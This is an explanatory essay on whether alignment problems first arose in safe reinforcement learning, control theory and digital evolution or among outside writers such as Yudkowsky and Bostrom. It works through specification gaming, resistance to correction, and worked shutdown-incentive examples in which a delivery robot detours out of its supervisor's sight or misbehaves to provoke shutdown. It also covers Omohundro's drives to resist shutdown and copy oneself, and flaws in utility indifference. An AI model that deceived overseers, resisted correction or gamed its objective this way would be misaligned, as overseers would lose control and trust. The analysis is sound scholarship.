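# Safe reinforcement learning, control theory and digital evolution as early encounters with alignment problems

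## What counts as an alignment problem, and what the three traditions study

AI alignment is the problem of getting an artificial system to pursue what its designers or users intend. A computer cannot maximise an intention, so a designer has to give it a number to optimise instead, called the objective. The system then searches for the behaviour that maximises this number, or minimises it if lower is better. Problems arise when the best-scoring behaviour is not what the designer intended.

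On one account, people outside computer science saw this trouble first. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, write that the AI safety paradigm "originates with philosophers like Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky", and that a technical research agenda followed from their concerns. They are describing the wider field of AI safety, not alignment by name. Bostrom is an academic philosopher, but Yudkowsky is a self-taught writer and researcher, so the claim about alignment would be that philosophers and independent writers outside computer science invented it.

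In 1994 Karl Sims, a computer graphics researcher, scored simulated creatures by their average speed over the ground, hoping they would evolve to walk. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) recounts that the creatures instead became tall and rigid and picked up speed by falling over. Sims had to change the test so that falling over no longer earned a high score.

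Sims worked in digital evolution, the breeding of programs and simulated organisms through copying, random variation and selection. Researchers ran into comparable trouble in two other technical traditions, control theory, which is the mathematics of keeping a physical system on a desired course, and safe reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and reward under limits on the harm it may do. Whether they met the same problem or only a similar-looking one depends on what counts as an alignment problem.

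### One errand, three objectives

Suppose that an office wants a wheeled robot to carry parcels from the post room to people's desks.

A reinforcement learning researcher would describe the errand as a Markov decision process, a model of step-by-step choice. Its state is a record of the situation at one moment: where the robot is, how much charge the battery holds, whether the parcel is on board. An action is something the robot can do next, such as turning left or setting the parcel down, and transition probabilities give the chance of each next state after each action. The reward is a number that arrives at every step, perhaps 100 points when the parcel enters the right office and minus 1 for every second on the way. A policy is a rule that says which action to take in each state. The objective is to find the policy $\pi$ with the largest expected total reward:

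$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}\,r(s_t,a_t)\right]$$

Here $s_t$ and $a_t$ are the state and action at step $t$, and the discount factor $\gamma$, a number slightly below 1, makes early reward count for more than late reward. In safe reinforcement learning, the researcher adds a second quantity, which equals 1 whenever the robot bumps into someone and 0 otherwise, and accepts only policies that keep the expected number of bumps under a set limit. This makes the model a constrained Markov decision process. The robot usually starts without knowing the transition probabilities and has to learn by trial and error.

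A control engineer would start from the plant, the physical system that the controller acts on: here the motors, the wheels and the load. The controller is the rule that turns measurements into commands, so it does the job that a policy does in reinforcement learning. Let $e_t$ be the robot's distance from its planned route and $u_t$ the steering command. A very simple model of the plant is $e_{t+1}=a\,e_t+b\,u_t$, where the engineer measures or estimates the numbers $a$ and $b$, and a typical objective is to minimise the cost

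$$J=\sum_{t}\left(q\,e_t^2+\rho\,u_t^2\right)$$

The weights $q$ and $\rho$ set the relative penalties for straying and for steering hard. Using the model, the engineer can calculate the best controller before the robot moves. It has the form $u_t=-k\,e_t$, a correction proportional to the error.

In digital evolution nobody derives the controller. The researcher generates many candidates at random, each a list of numbers $g$ that fixes how the motors respond to the sensors, runs them all in a simulator, and breeds from those that score best. The score is the fitness function, which Lehman and colleagues define as an automated criterion for selection; their example is to rate a legged robot by how far it walks before it falls. For the delivery robot it might be

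$$f(g)=D_{\text{start}}-D_{\text{end}}$$

that is, the distance to the desk at the start of a one-minute run less the distance at its end. Copies of the winners, with small random changes, make up the next generation. Some digital evolution imitates natural selection instead, with organisms competing for memory or processor time and no explicit fitness function. There the researcher has asked for nothing in particular, which makes it harder to say that an outcome missed the point.

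Reward, cost and fitness are three names for the objective, and each of these formulas fails to capture part of what the designer wants. A robot that throws the parcel through the office door still collects its 100 points. The cost $J$ contains no term for a colleague standing on the planned route. A candidate that drives up to the wall behind the desk and stays there may outscore one that has started down the corridor towards the door.

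### Five component problems

Almost any engineering failure will pass for an alignment problem if the term stays loose. It is fairer to break it into five narrower problems and ask which of them each tradition posed. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, supply the first four. Their research agenda, by authors at Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley, concerns accidents: unintended and harmful behaviour that comes from poor design. (They arrive at five problems themselves, because they treat side effects and reward hacking separately.)

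1. A wrong objective. The designer has written down a quantity whose best solution is not what anyone wanted, so that even perfect learning from unlimited data would end badly. Side effects arise when the objective covers the task and leaves out everything else: a cleaning robot knocks over a vase because that is quicker. In reward hacking, also called specification gaming, some easy trick satisfies the formula and defeats its purpose: the robot shuts off its vision and finds no mess. The remedy in both cases is a better objective, so they count as one problem.

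2. An objective that is too costly to evaluate often. The designer could judge any single result correctly, but not thousands of them. Someone can open a parcel and check the contents; nobody will do so at every delivery, so the robot learns from a cheaper signal, such as a scanned signature, and picks up that signal's errors. Amodei and colleagues call this the problem of scalable oversight. One experiment they propose is to show a learner its reward in only a random 10% of its trial runs and see whether it learns nearly as fast.

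3. Harm done while learning. The objective may be right and the final policy excellent, and yet the robot has to try unfamiliar actions to get there. A common recipe is to pick a random action some small fraction of the time. At 5%, a thousand steps beside a staircase include about fifty random ones. Safe exploration means learning by trial while avoiding trials whose harm nobody can undo.

4. Failure when conditions or the model differ. A machine learning system may meet inputs in use that are unlike its training data; Amodei and colleagues want it to perform well anyway and, where it cannot, to detect that it is performing badly. Control engineers face a gap between the model and the plant. Take $a=1$, $b=1$ and $k=1.5$ for the delivery robot. Each error then turns into $(a-bk)=-0.5$ times itself, so it halves at every step. If the true $b$ is 1.4, perhaps because the tyres grip better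 than the engineer assumed, the factor becomes $-1.1$ and the errors grow without end. Robustness is the property of continuing to work in spite of such a difference.

5. A system that resists correction. The people in charge see that something is wrong and try to stop or change the system, and the system's objective gives it an incentive to prevent them.

The wording of the fourth problem is deliberately broader than "distributional shift", the term Amodei and colleagues use. Using only their term would exclude much of control theory by definition, and so would not properly test a historical claim.

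*Concrete Problems* mentions shutdown only in passing. The fifth problem comes from work on corrigibility. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) calls a system corrigible if it cooperates with what its creators regard as a corrective intervention. At a minimum, the system must tolerate attempts to alter it or turn it off, not manipulate or deceive its programmers, tend to repair broken safety measures or at least report the breakage, and preserve the programmers' ability to correct it, including in any new systems it builds. In *New paper* (2014), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that employed three of the four authors, presented corrigibility as a new problem area in "Friendly AI research".

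An ordinary objective works against all this. Suppose the delivery robot expects 100 points for finishing its round and 0 if a supervisor presses the off switch, and it puts the chance of a press at 30%. Carrying on as normal has an expected reward of 0.7 × 100 = 70 points. A detour out of the supervisor's sight lowers the reward for finishing to 95 but cuts the chance of a press to 10%, so its expected reward is 0.9 × 95 = 85.5. A robot that maximises expected reward takes the detour. Rewarding it for being shut down creates the opposite problem, because the robot then has an incentive to get itself shut down. If a shutdown earns 200 points, carrying on has an expected reward of 0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × 200 = 130. Bad behaviour that lowers the reward for finishing to 95 and raises the chance of a press to 60% has an expected reward of 0.4 × 95 + 0.6 × 200 = 158.

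Soares and colleagues prove both results in general, for shutdown payoffs that are too low and too high. Equal payoffs (100 and 100 in the example) remove the incentive to cause or prevent shutdown, but they knew of no objective that met all their requirements at once. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) extends the negative result to reinforcement learning, concluding that no single reward whose discounted sum an agent maximises can satisfy all five of the 2015 criteria across a broad class of decision processes, each with an off action and a way for the agent to overwrite its reward. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) proposes a narrower requirement, that in specified circumstances the agent should not try to prevent requests to shut down. The agent may invite such requests, because an agent whose actions would lead to catastrophe perhaps should.

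The narrow version is more lenient toward older work, but an emergency stop on a factory robot still does not meet it. Soares and colleagues observe that it is easy to make a simple machine stop when someone presses a button, and that the difficulty begins only when the machine has options such as disabling the shutdown code or persuading people not to press the button. A tradition counts as having posed the fifth problem if someone in it asked whether the system would score better by preventing its own correction.

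### Precursors, independence and three senses of "outside"

A precursor is earlier work that posed the same problem, even if it did not solve the problem and later researchers did not know of the work. The problem is the same if the failure has the same cause once reward, cost and fitness are translated into one another. A researcher who only patches a faulty score has encountered a wrong objective but has not posed the problem, which requires a further step, such as asking why scores go wrong in that way.

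Two lines of work are independent if neither drew on the other, whether through citation, shared colleagues or conversation. A citation is good evidence of contact, but a missing citation is weaker evidence of independence, particularly for digital evolution, whose anecdotes spread mostly by word of mouth, according to Lehman and colleagues. Contact can also be partial. Soares and colleagues cite a 2002 circuit-evolution experiment by Jon Bird and Paul Layzell, so they knew at least one result from that tradition, but this is little evidence of how much else they had read.

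The historical claim can be true under one of these notions and false under the other. If alignment researchers never read a given precursor, they may well have invented the problem independently, but they were not the first to do so.

"Outside computer science" can refer to at least three things: the originators' training or trade, the institutions where they worked and published, or the discipline that supplied their concepts. The answer for *Corrigibility* depends on the reading. Its authors worked at MIRI and at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, where the fourth author had a philosophy affiliation. They presented the paper at a workshop of the AAAI conference, one of the main meetings of AI researchers. Their central concept, the agent that maximises expected utility, goes back to the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern, and their example of a goal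 gone wrong is the one from circuit evolution.

Much of control theory developed in engineering and applied mathematics departments. If control engineers posed one of the five problems first, then that part of alignment began outside computer science, but not among philosophers or independent writers, so the claim would be only half right.

A field can form around problems that other people have already posed, and its members may have little chance to find out. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, define a field as any recognisably cohesive community of researchers who inquire into a subject, and they stress that its boundaries shape what its members read and with whom they collaborate. Historians of the field start their accounts at different points. Burden et al. (2023), in *From Turing’s Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, begin with Alan Turing, a founder of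 computer science.

### Timeline

- 1957: Richard Bellman publishes "A Markovian Decision Process".
- 1960: Rudolf Kalman publishes his theory of optimal control for linear systems with quadratic cost. Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, warns about machines whose purpose is not the one that people really desire.
- 1964: Kalman poses the inverse problem of optimal control.
- 1975: John Holland publishes *Adaptation in Natural and Artificial Systems*, a founding text on genetic algorithms.
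- 1978: John Doyle publishes "Guaranteed Margins for LQG Regulators", on robustness.
- 1994: Sims publishes "Evolving Virtual Creatures".
- 1999: Eitan Altman publishes *Constrained Markov Decision Processes*.
- 2000: Yudkowsky co-founds the Singularity Institute, later MIRI. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell publish "Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning".
- 2002: Bird and Layzell publish their circuit experiment.
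- 2005: Bostrom founds the Future of Humanity Institute.
- 2014: Bostrom publishes *Superintelligence*. MIRI releases *Corrigibility* in October and a research agenda, "Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests", in December.
- 2015: Javier García and Fernando Fernández publish a survey of safe reinforcement learning.
- 2016: Amodei and colleagues publish *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*.
- 2018: Lehman and colleagues publish their collection of anecdotes from digital evolution.

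## The case that alignment began outside computer science

Roytburg and Miller trace AI safety to Bostrom and Yudkowsky, and match parts of *Concrete Problems* with earlier writing. They connect side effects to Bostrom's story of a machine that makes paperclips, reward hacking to Yudkowsky's scenarios of deceptive goal-seeking, and scalable oversight to the difficulty of supervising a superintelligence. They work in computing departments, at Carnegie Mellon and Emory, so they are not claiming credit for their own discipline. But they assert this lineage in a few sentences of background. Their own research maps co-authorship in 6,442 conference papers from 2020 to 2025, and such data cannot show where ideas came from twenty years earlier.

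Burden et al. give a fuller history, which begins with Turing but treats most thought before 2000 as speculation. They date the start of formal work to the 2000s, in a section mainly about Yudkowsky and Bostrom. In their view, the method changed then, as writers began to model a machine as a rational agent that maximises expected value and to work out what such an agent would do in the real world.

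Set out as an argument, the account has three premises:

1. The central alignment problem concerns a capable system that pursues a wrong goal and resists correction.
2. Nobody in the technical fields had posed this problem.
3. The people who did pose it worked outside university departments.

The first premise is partly a choice of definition. It treats resistance to correction as the central problem, so anyone who thinks safe exploration or robustness matters just as much can accept the other two premises and still reject the conclusion. The second premise also depends on resistance, because Wiener had already warned about machines with the wrong purpose in 1960. Whether the three technical traditions ever raised the problem of resistance has to be checked in their own literature. The third premise is too strong, because Bostrom's institute was part of Oxford. A more defensible version would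 say "outside computer science departments".

### From docile machines to basic drives

The mathematician I. J. Good, who had worked with Turing on wartime codebreaking, argued in 1965 that a machine able to outdo people at every intellectual activity could also design better machines, which would set off an "intelligence explosion". He added that such a machine would be the last invention people need make, provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". He gave no argument in that passage about whether it would be docile. Vernor Vinge, a computer science professor and science fiction writer, built on Good in 1993 and warned of human extinction.

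In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001), Yudkowsky set out to describe the design and cognitive architecture that would make an AI benevolent. According to *Creating Friendly AI*, a summary on the Alignment Forum, the book-length text covers how to build a goal system, but not how to build intelligence or which goals to put in. Burden et al. describe its central idea as a system whose main goal is to become friendlier, and which revises its notion of friendliness in the light of experience. The programmers' first statement of the goal is therefore provisional, which makes the design an early attempt at a correctable system.

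Yudkowsky announced the text on a mailing list in April 2001, in a message headed *"Friendly AI" appears at last!*. He had planned a small companion to another paper, but after eight months it was more than twice as long as the rest of that paper. The topics he listed include "wireheading", in which a system stimulates its own reward signal instead of doing what the reward was meant to encourage. His own institute published the text, so no journal or conference reviewed it first. Burden et al. report that he has since called most of his work from before 2002 obsolete. That does not affect his claim to have posed the problem early.

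Bostrom's paperclip example dates from 2003. As Burden et al. retell it, a superintelligent system tasked with making as many paperclips as possible turns the Earth and everyone on it into a paperclip factory. It also has an incentive to stop its overseers from interfering, since interference means fewer paperclips. Asking for one million paperclips and then a safe shutdown doesn't solve the problem, because the system can never be certain of its count. Suppose one count makes it 99.9% sure that there are a million, and a second would make it 99.99% sure. If the objective contains only the million paperclips, nothing outweighs even this tiny gain, so the system has reason to recount, or to turn the planet into counting equipment. Bostrom calls this "perverse instantiation". In the terms used here, the objective is wrong, and the system resists correction as a result.

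Steve Omohundro, a computer scientist, gave the general argument for that consequence in "The Basic AI Drives" (2008). He considers a robot whose only goal is to play good chess. Without special precautions, he argues, it will resist being turned off, try to break into other machines to copy itself, and acquire resources without regard for anyone's safety. The robot would do these things without being programmed to, because they help it play chess, as they would help with almost any goal. It cannot play chess if it is switched off, for example. Burden et al. list self-improvement, rational behaviour and the preservation of goals among his other drives. Bostrom later called the general pattern instrumental convergence.

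Goal preservation matters most directly when programmers try to correct a system. Suppose a system maximises $U$ and learns that its programmers meant to give it a different goal, $U^*$. Soares and colleagues point out that switching to $U^*$ would score badly by $U$, so the system has an incentive to prevent the switch even if it fully understands the mistake. *Shutdown Buttons and Corrigibility*, an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, uses the example of a system that maximises the number of titanium cubes. There will be more cubes in future if some agent is trying to make them, and the system is itself such an agent, so it does best by keeping its current goal.

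In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016), Omohundro recalls people in his audiences standing up, red in the face, to object to his argument. Responsible Intelligent Systems makes a calmer objection in *The fantasies around basic AI drives* (2018). A chess program searches among chess moves, and its goal has meaning only within that search space, so more computing power would never lead it to guard its plug. This is right for a program whose only actions are chess moves, but it does not apply to a robot that moves around a room and whose model of the world includes the plug. In terms of Markov decision processes, Omohundro's argument requires that "switched off" be among the states the system models and that at least one of its actions change the chance of getting there. Omohundro's conclusion therefore does not hold for every program that has a goal.

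### The shutdown argument, step by step

Soares and colleagues modeled the off switch as a small mathematical problem. The agent acts, the programmers press a shutdown button or leave it alone, and the agent acts again. One objective, $U_N$, covers normal operation and is the programmers' possibly flawed first attempt at stating what they want. The other, $U_S$, rewards shutting down. The natural way to combine them is to count $U_N$ if nobody presses the button and $U_S$ if somebody does, but it is difficult to decide how large to make the reward for shutting down.

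Let $v$ be the reward for finishing the task and $s$ the reward for shutting down when told to. If the agent carries on as normal, the chance of a press is $p$. By deceiving or avoiding its supervisors it can lower that chance by $d$, at a cost $c$ to the task. Comparing the two expected rewards shows that evasion pays whenever

$$s<(v-c)-\frac{(1-p)\,c}{d}$$

For the delivery robot's detour out of its supervisor's sight, the right-hand side is 95 − 17.5 = 77.5, which is the lower limit. The same comparison for misbehaving to bring on a shutdown gives an upper limit of about 106.7. Between these limits, the robot gains nothing from either trick.

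That margin depends on how many points the system loses by manipulating people. If each trick loses it 1 point instead of 5, the limits move to 95.5 and about 101.3, and as the loss approaches zero, only a reward of exactly 100 is safe. Soares and colleagues note the same dependence. A more capable system would presumably find ways to influence people that lose it fewer points, which would narrow the margin.

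Nor does an exact match last. If the lift breaks down and the robot now expects only 40 points from its round, a shutdown worth 100 is attractive; if extra parcels raise the expected total to 200, the robot again has a reason to avoid the button. Stuart Armstrong, the Oxford co-author, had proposed a correction that moves with the circumstances, called utility indifference. In simplified form, the agent receives $U_N$ if nobody presses the button and $U_S+f(a)$ if somebody does, where $a$ is its first action and

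$$f(a)=\mathbb{E}[U_N\mid\text{no press};a]-\mathbb{E}[U_S\mid\text{press};a]$$

The first term adds the value the agent would have expected without the interruption. The second subtracts the value it expects from shutting down. An action then has the same expected value whether or not the button is pressed, so the agent will not give up any value to change the chance of a press, and it does shut down when told to. However, it chooses its first action exactly as if nobody will ever press the button, which distorts its behaviour in two ways.

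One distortion concerns the machines the agent builds. Suppose it is writing software for heavy construction equipment and could make the equipment halt when someone presses the button, with slight extra effort. The effort reduces utility under $U_N$, and the formula cancels any benefit under $U_S$. The agent therefore skips the safeguard, however small the effort and however bad the result of a failed shutdown.

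The other concerns bad news. Suppose the agent receives 10 points if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. If it only watches the toss, its expected reward is 5. But it could also build a small mechanical arm that presses the button whenever the coin shows tails. The button would then stay unpressed only if the coin showed heads, so the expected reward given no press would be 10, and the formula would also give the agent 10 when the button was pressed. The agent therefore builds the arm. In a more dangerous setting, it might commit itself to destructive acts after every disappointment, so that people shut it down.

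Soares and colleagues thought that treating hypothetical events differently might solve the problem with bad news, but that the neglect of safeguards would be harder to fix because the compensation itself causes it. They also rejected two simpler remedies. The first, penalizing deception, leaves the incentive in place, so the system keeps searching for ways to mislead people that the penalty's definition does not cover. They compared this to fixing a toaster that burns bread by adding a refrigerating element. The second is to make the system uncertain about its goal, an approach that Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, came to favour. In slides on the off-switch problem, he argues that a robot unsure of the true human objective has an interest in letting a person switch it off, since the person will do so only when that leads to a better outcome. *Corrigibility* warns that the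 programmers may also err in telling the system how to learn the goal. If they define the goal as the internal satisfaction of all humans, the system may find that drugs supply it, and would resist anyone who tried to stop it from drugging people.

All this concerns agents that maximise expected utility, a description that real systems may not closely fit. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that programmers cannot open up a modern AI and set its utility function. They compare the model to the frictionless planes in physics exercises, arguing that anyone who cannot solve the simple case will do no better with the complicated one. For the history, it matters more that someone asked the question precisely, and the outsiders have a strong case that they did. Yudkowsky and Soares also recall running workshops at which mathematicians, including an International Mathematical Olympiad gold medallist, failed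 to find a good solution, and they say that journal editors and funders struggled to see what the problem was. Both men have a stake in this account, but it fits the second premise.

### Where the name came from

In the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares write that the corrigibility paper also introduced the term "AI alignment problem", where they had previously spoken of the "friendly AI problem" and others of the "control problem". But the phrase "alignment problem" does not appear in the paper as published by AAAI. That version uses the adjective "aligned" twice, once for a system "in a deep sense aligned with its programmers' motivations". MIRI announced the paper on 18 October 2014 under the older label, Friendly AI.

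The change seems to have come a few weeks later. A contributor to *When was the term AI alignment coined*, an online discussion, reports that MIRI still used "Friendly AI" in drafts of its research agenda on 23 October but had switched to "aligned AI" by 20 November. The same contributor recalls that Russell suggested the word to MIRI that year, and that MIRI dropped "value" from "value alignment" so that nobody would think learning values was the whole problem. Another participant asked Russell in person, and Russell said he had not coined the name.

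An answer in a second forum thread, *Resolved Who else prefers AI alignment to AI safety*, traces the term to "the value alignment problem" in a November 2014 essay by Russell. It also cites a little-cited 2002 AAAI paper on "value alignment" by Shapiro and Shachter, and concludes that nearly all current use of "AI alignment" derives at least partly from MIRI's. The evidence is mostly recollection, and it is stronger for MIRI having spread the term than for MIRI having invented it.

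Russell's essay said that a system's utility function may not match human values, and that any sufficiently capable system will prefer to ensure its own survival and acquire resources. These two claims make up the first premise, and Russell credited Omohundro and Bostrom with the substantial arguments for them. FHI, Bostrom's institute, presented the essay as a description of its own position. Five years earlier, the 2009 edition of Russell and Peter Norvig's AI textbook had discussed Friendly AI and cited Yudkowsky. So at least one leading computer scientist was drawing on the outsiders for this part of alignment.

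### The computer scientists in the story

If "outside computer science" refers to training, the third premise is false for several of the people it relies on. Omohundro and Vinge were computer scientists. Soares, who has a degree in computer science and economics, left Google to join MIRI in 2014. Good was a mathematician.

Defenders of this case can reply that these people were writing outside their fields' normal research. Good put "speculations" in his title. Vinge was a professor of computer science, but he took no visible part in the groups that formed to work on alignment. Omohundro took his reasoning from von Neumann's mathematical economics. In *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, Benson-Tilsen and Soares call the arguments about drives "primarily philosophical" and set out to formalise them for that reason.

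The reply makes the claim true regardless of the history, because it counts any computer scientist who writes about uncontrollable machines as an outsider. The claim is stronger if it is about institutions, since the sustained work began at a small non-profit and a philosopher's institute, whatever degrees their staff held. If it is about concepts, the evidence is mixed. Expected utility came from mathematics and economics, but Burden et al. observe that AI research in general was moving towards rational agents in the same years.

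In an online forum discussion, people close to the field wondered why no established academic had founded it. Vinge's essay had been available since 1993, yet the people who founded the field were then very young. Yudkowsky at first wanted to speed up the arrival of superhuman AI and turned to safety only around 2000, and Bostrom became interested as a doctoral student. One participant in the discussion had read Vinge's fiction as a student and worried about an AI takeover, but went into cryptography, assuming that plenty of smarter people would work on the problem.

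One explanation offered there is that newcomers usually start new fields, because older researchers have absorbed the existing ways of thinking and have more to lose. Another participant countered that far more established people founded cryptography, game theory and the theory of computation, but granted that those fields were narrower and more mathematical at the start. Both sides assume that nobody had yet taken up the problem. If engineers had already posed it in their own vocabulary, the absence of an academic founder is much easier to explain.

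## The case that engineers had the problems first, and a middle view

Some researchers hold that engineers had been working on these problems all along. In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) argue that AI safety has "historical roots in systems engineering" and extends the older practice of making aircraft, medicines and computer networks safe. They object to equating AI safety with preventing human extinction because they fear this shuts out researchers who care about safety for other reasons.

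Kasirzadeh (2025), in *From Doomsday to Due Diligence*, calls it "ahistorical" to treat AI as an outlier among technologies. She writes that aviation, nuclear power, pharmaceuticals and cybersecurity each produced a specialised science of safety, but that all of them build in redundancy, monitor continuously, and pair technical standards with rules that change as evidence accumulates.

Like Roytburg and Miller, they write about AI safety in general. Alignment is only part of that field, so evidence that AI safety came from engineering would show that alignment did too only if it also covered wrong objectives and resistance to correction.

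### How the review worked

Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh base their case on a systematic review. They searched Web of Science and Scopus for papers whose title, abstract or keywords contained a term for AI or machine learning, a word beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align", and a word or word stem for a stage in a system's life, such as "design", "train", "operat" or "delet". The search closed on 1 November 2023 and found 2,666 papers, not counting duplicates. They added 117 more through snowball sampling, which meant following citations outward from 11 starting papers, including *Concrete Problems* and others on teaching human values to machines.

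Two rounds of reading, first of titles and abstracts and then of whole papers, cut the total to 383. These rounds removed papers that were not mainly about AI, did not state a clear need for safe AI algorithms, or had results that applied only to one narrow use.

They then used mapping software to group terms that tend to occur together in titles and abstracts. This gave four clusters, and they matched each with an older discipline:

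| Cluster | Typical topics | Older discipline |
|---|---|---|
| Motivations and concerns | trust, accountability, effects on health and society | aviation and medical safety |
| Safe reinforcement learning | controlling agents under constraints in uncertain surroundings | control theory and systems engineering |
| Supervised learning | accuracy, generalisation, tolerance of noise and outliers | reliability engineering |
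| Adversarial attacks and defence | inputs designed to fool neural networks | cybersecurity |

The cluster on safe reinforcement learning matters most for the history of alignment. Its typical questions are mathematical, such as whether the learner converges on a good policy, how much data it needs, and whether it stays within its constraints. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh write that this work "directly mirrors the principles of control theory and systems engineering".

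They also sorted the papers by the risk that each one addresses. Of the eight types, noise and outliers had the most papers. "Undesirable behavior", which includes corrigibility, self-modifying agents and human extinction, had the fewest, so the problem at the centre of the outsiders' case is in the smallest group. Wrong objectives received somewhat more attention than that suggests, because papers on agents whose goals depart from human preferences mostly fall under "lack of control enforcement", which ranks fourth.

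### Why the count does not settle who came first

The search terms explain part of this result. A paper on classifying photographs when some of the labels are wrong will probably contain the word "robust", whereas a paper on wireheading may contain none of the three safety words. The search included "align", and several starting papers came from alignment research, so the design took some account of the subject. But it left out online forums, where much of the early discussion took place. The small share of papers on corrigibility may therefore reflect where its researchers published as well as how few there were.

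The database search also leaves out engineering that the argument needs. It could find only papers that mentioned AI or machine learning in their title, abstract or keywords, and Doyle's 1978 paper on robustness or Sims's on evolved creatures would have had to meet that condition to appear in it. The search terms therefore favour engineering research within AI and tend to miss the earlier engineering that the historical claim is about.

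A survey of what existed in 2023 also can't show that engineers encountered the problems first, though it can show that most AI safety research looks like engineering. The yearly counts start in 2015, and Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh observe growth from 2016 onwards. By then Bostrom had published *Superintelligence* and MIRI had released *Corrigibility*.

Most of the links that Amodei and colleagues draw to older disciplines are resemblances. Two groups may both study constraints because one learned from the other, or because anyone who runs dangerous machinery needs constraints. They claim descent in one case, formal verification, which AI researchers adopted from people who check software and hardware. They mention an impressive example, the verification of the entire federal aircraft collision avoidance system in the United States. But verification only proves that a system meets its specification,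 so the proof can succeed even if the specification omits something that people care about.

One of the review's findings counts against a strong version of the engineering view. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh find that technical and computational difficulties were the main motive for earlier research on training safer agents, an area that includes constrained Markov decision processes. Only recent studies explicitly aim to match the machine's reward to human goals.

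The two acknowledge that their search captures a single moment in a fast-moving field, and that requiring peer review excludes much of the research, which snowball sampling only partly makes up for. They assigned keywords to the papers themselves, which introduces some bias, though they expect its effect on their conclusions to be minimal. They also acknowledge leaving out LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum, which they call central platforms for some communities. Their main aim was to show how broad AI safety research is, and the evidence is much better for that purpose.

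Kasirzadeh anticipates the objection that fixes for current systems will not scale to a superintelligence. She replies that safety engineering has always advanced step by step, and gives the example of early aircraft inspections, which grew over decades into today's airworthiness rules. Her reply is reasonable for robustness and monitoring but weaker for resistance to correction, because an AI system, unlike an aircraft, could gain by misleading its inspectors.

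Harding and Kirk-Giannini reject both ways of drawing the boundary. They would define AI safety by its aim, so that a project belongs to the field if and only if it tries to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems. On this definition, research on bias and privacy belongs, and a project needs neither a focus on future catastrophes nor a background in safety engineering. Most control theory before AI would not belong, since its authors were not trying to make AI less harmful. It could still be a precursor to the field, because a precursor need not share the field's aim.

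### Help from people who were not trying to help

In 2020, effective altruists, who try to direct money and careers to where they do the most good, disagreed about how much such work is worth. Many of them thought that almost nobody worked on AI safety; one 2017 estimate was fewer than 100 people worldwide. Gavin Leech (2020), then a PhD student, replied in *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large* that such figures leave out academics who study robustness, transparency and similar topics for their own reasons. He counted FHI, MIRI and the safety teams at DeepMind and OpenAI as part of the movement's contribution.

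He estimated the relevant share of academic AI research roughly as follows:

$$\text{relevant share}=(C\times CS+S)\times SL$$

Here $C$ is the share of research that aims at greater capabilities and $S$ the share that aims at near-term safety. $CS$ is the fraction of capabilities work that also helps with near-term safety, and $SL$ is the fraction of near-term safety work that carries over to the long-term problem. Suppose, for illustration, that $C$ is 80%, $S$ is 5%, and both fractions are 10%. The relevant share is then 1.3%. Leech estimated that 84,000 to 103,000 academic computer scientists worked on AI, and 1.3% of 90,000 is 1,170 people. He then assumed that this work is 80% less effective than work aimed directly at the problem, which makes it equivalent to 234 people working on the problem directly. For comparison, he counted 94 people who had posted on the Alignment Forum since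 late 2018, 37 of them full-time.

The estimate depends heavily on $SL$, the share of near-term safety work that carries over. If that share is only 1%, the 234 shrinks to 23. Leech concedes that the figure would be near zero if short-term and long-term safety were separate kinds of problem, and he warns readers not to trust his model's average outputs. He is confident only that the academic contribution is notable.

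*Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety*, another forum post, gives a less optimistic view of robustness. Its table of scores, which it describes as entirely subjective, gives research on robustness to unfamiliar inputs 1 out of 10 for helping to prevent existential catastrophe. Agent foundations, the theory of idealised reasoning agents that MIRI pursued, gets 3. The table also rates robustness as less neglected in 2015, at 5 against 9 for agent foundations. So a large earlier literature may contribute little to the problem that alignment researchers care about most.

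Leech's readers mostly criticized the discount. One thought that alignment "probably requires really focused attention" and that people trying to do something else would rarely help with its core. This reader credited the movement's own researchers with something like 70% of the work, weighted by value. The reader also noted that Leech's nine academic contributions spanned two decades, and named two from the movement in a single year that seemed more important. Leech replied that he had come across the nine without searching systematically. Another reader agreed that some overlap exists but doubted that most of the research areas Leech listed would matter much for the long-term problem. This reader added that a similar argument could be made about almost any field, and that nobody would say animal welfare gets enough attention merely because universities are full of people who study animals.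 A third proposed separating work that improves a whole field from work on the problem itself, because general progress seldom solves a hard problem outside the field's main interests.

This exchange is about usefulness, so it bears only indirectly on who had the problems first. Leech's dated examples start with AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal reinforcement learner, in 2000. Yudkowsky co-founded his institute that same year, so the examples do not give academics a long lead. Several are also tools that alignment researchers later found useful, rather than statements of an alignment problem.

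Empowerment, for example, had been defined mathematically by 2005, according to Leech's dating, but the idea of using it to limit side effects came later. It measures how much an agent's possible actions can influence its future state, so an agent locked in a small room has little of it and an agent with the key has more. Researchers often rewarded agents for having more. Amodei and colleagues considered penalising it instead, so that a robot would stay out of positions where it could easily do damage. They saw that the measure would not quite work for this. A button that cuts off electricity to a million homes counts as only one bit of empowerment, because the agent can either press it or not.

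### The parts and the frame

This suggests a middle view, in which the parts of the alignment problem already existed in separate literatures and the new step was treating them as a single problem. The best evidence comes from the same 2016 paper, where Amodei and colleagues write that safe exploration and distributional shift already had "a sizable body of prior work", whereas less existed on side effects and reward hacking and, "to a lesser extent", on scalable oversight. They call safe exploration arguably the most studied of the problems they discuss.

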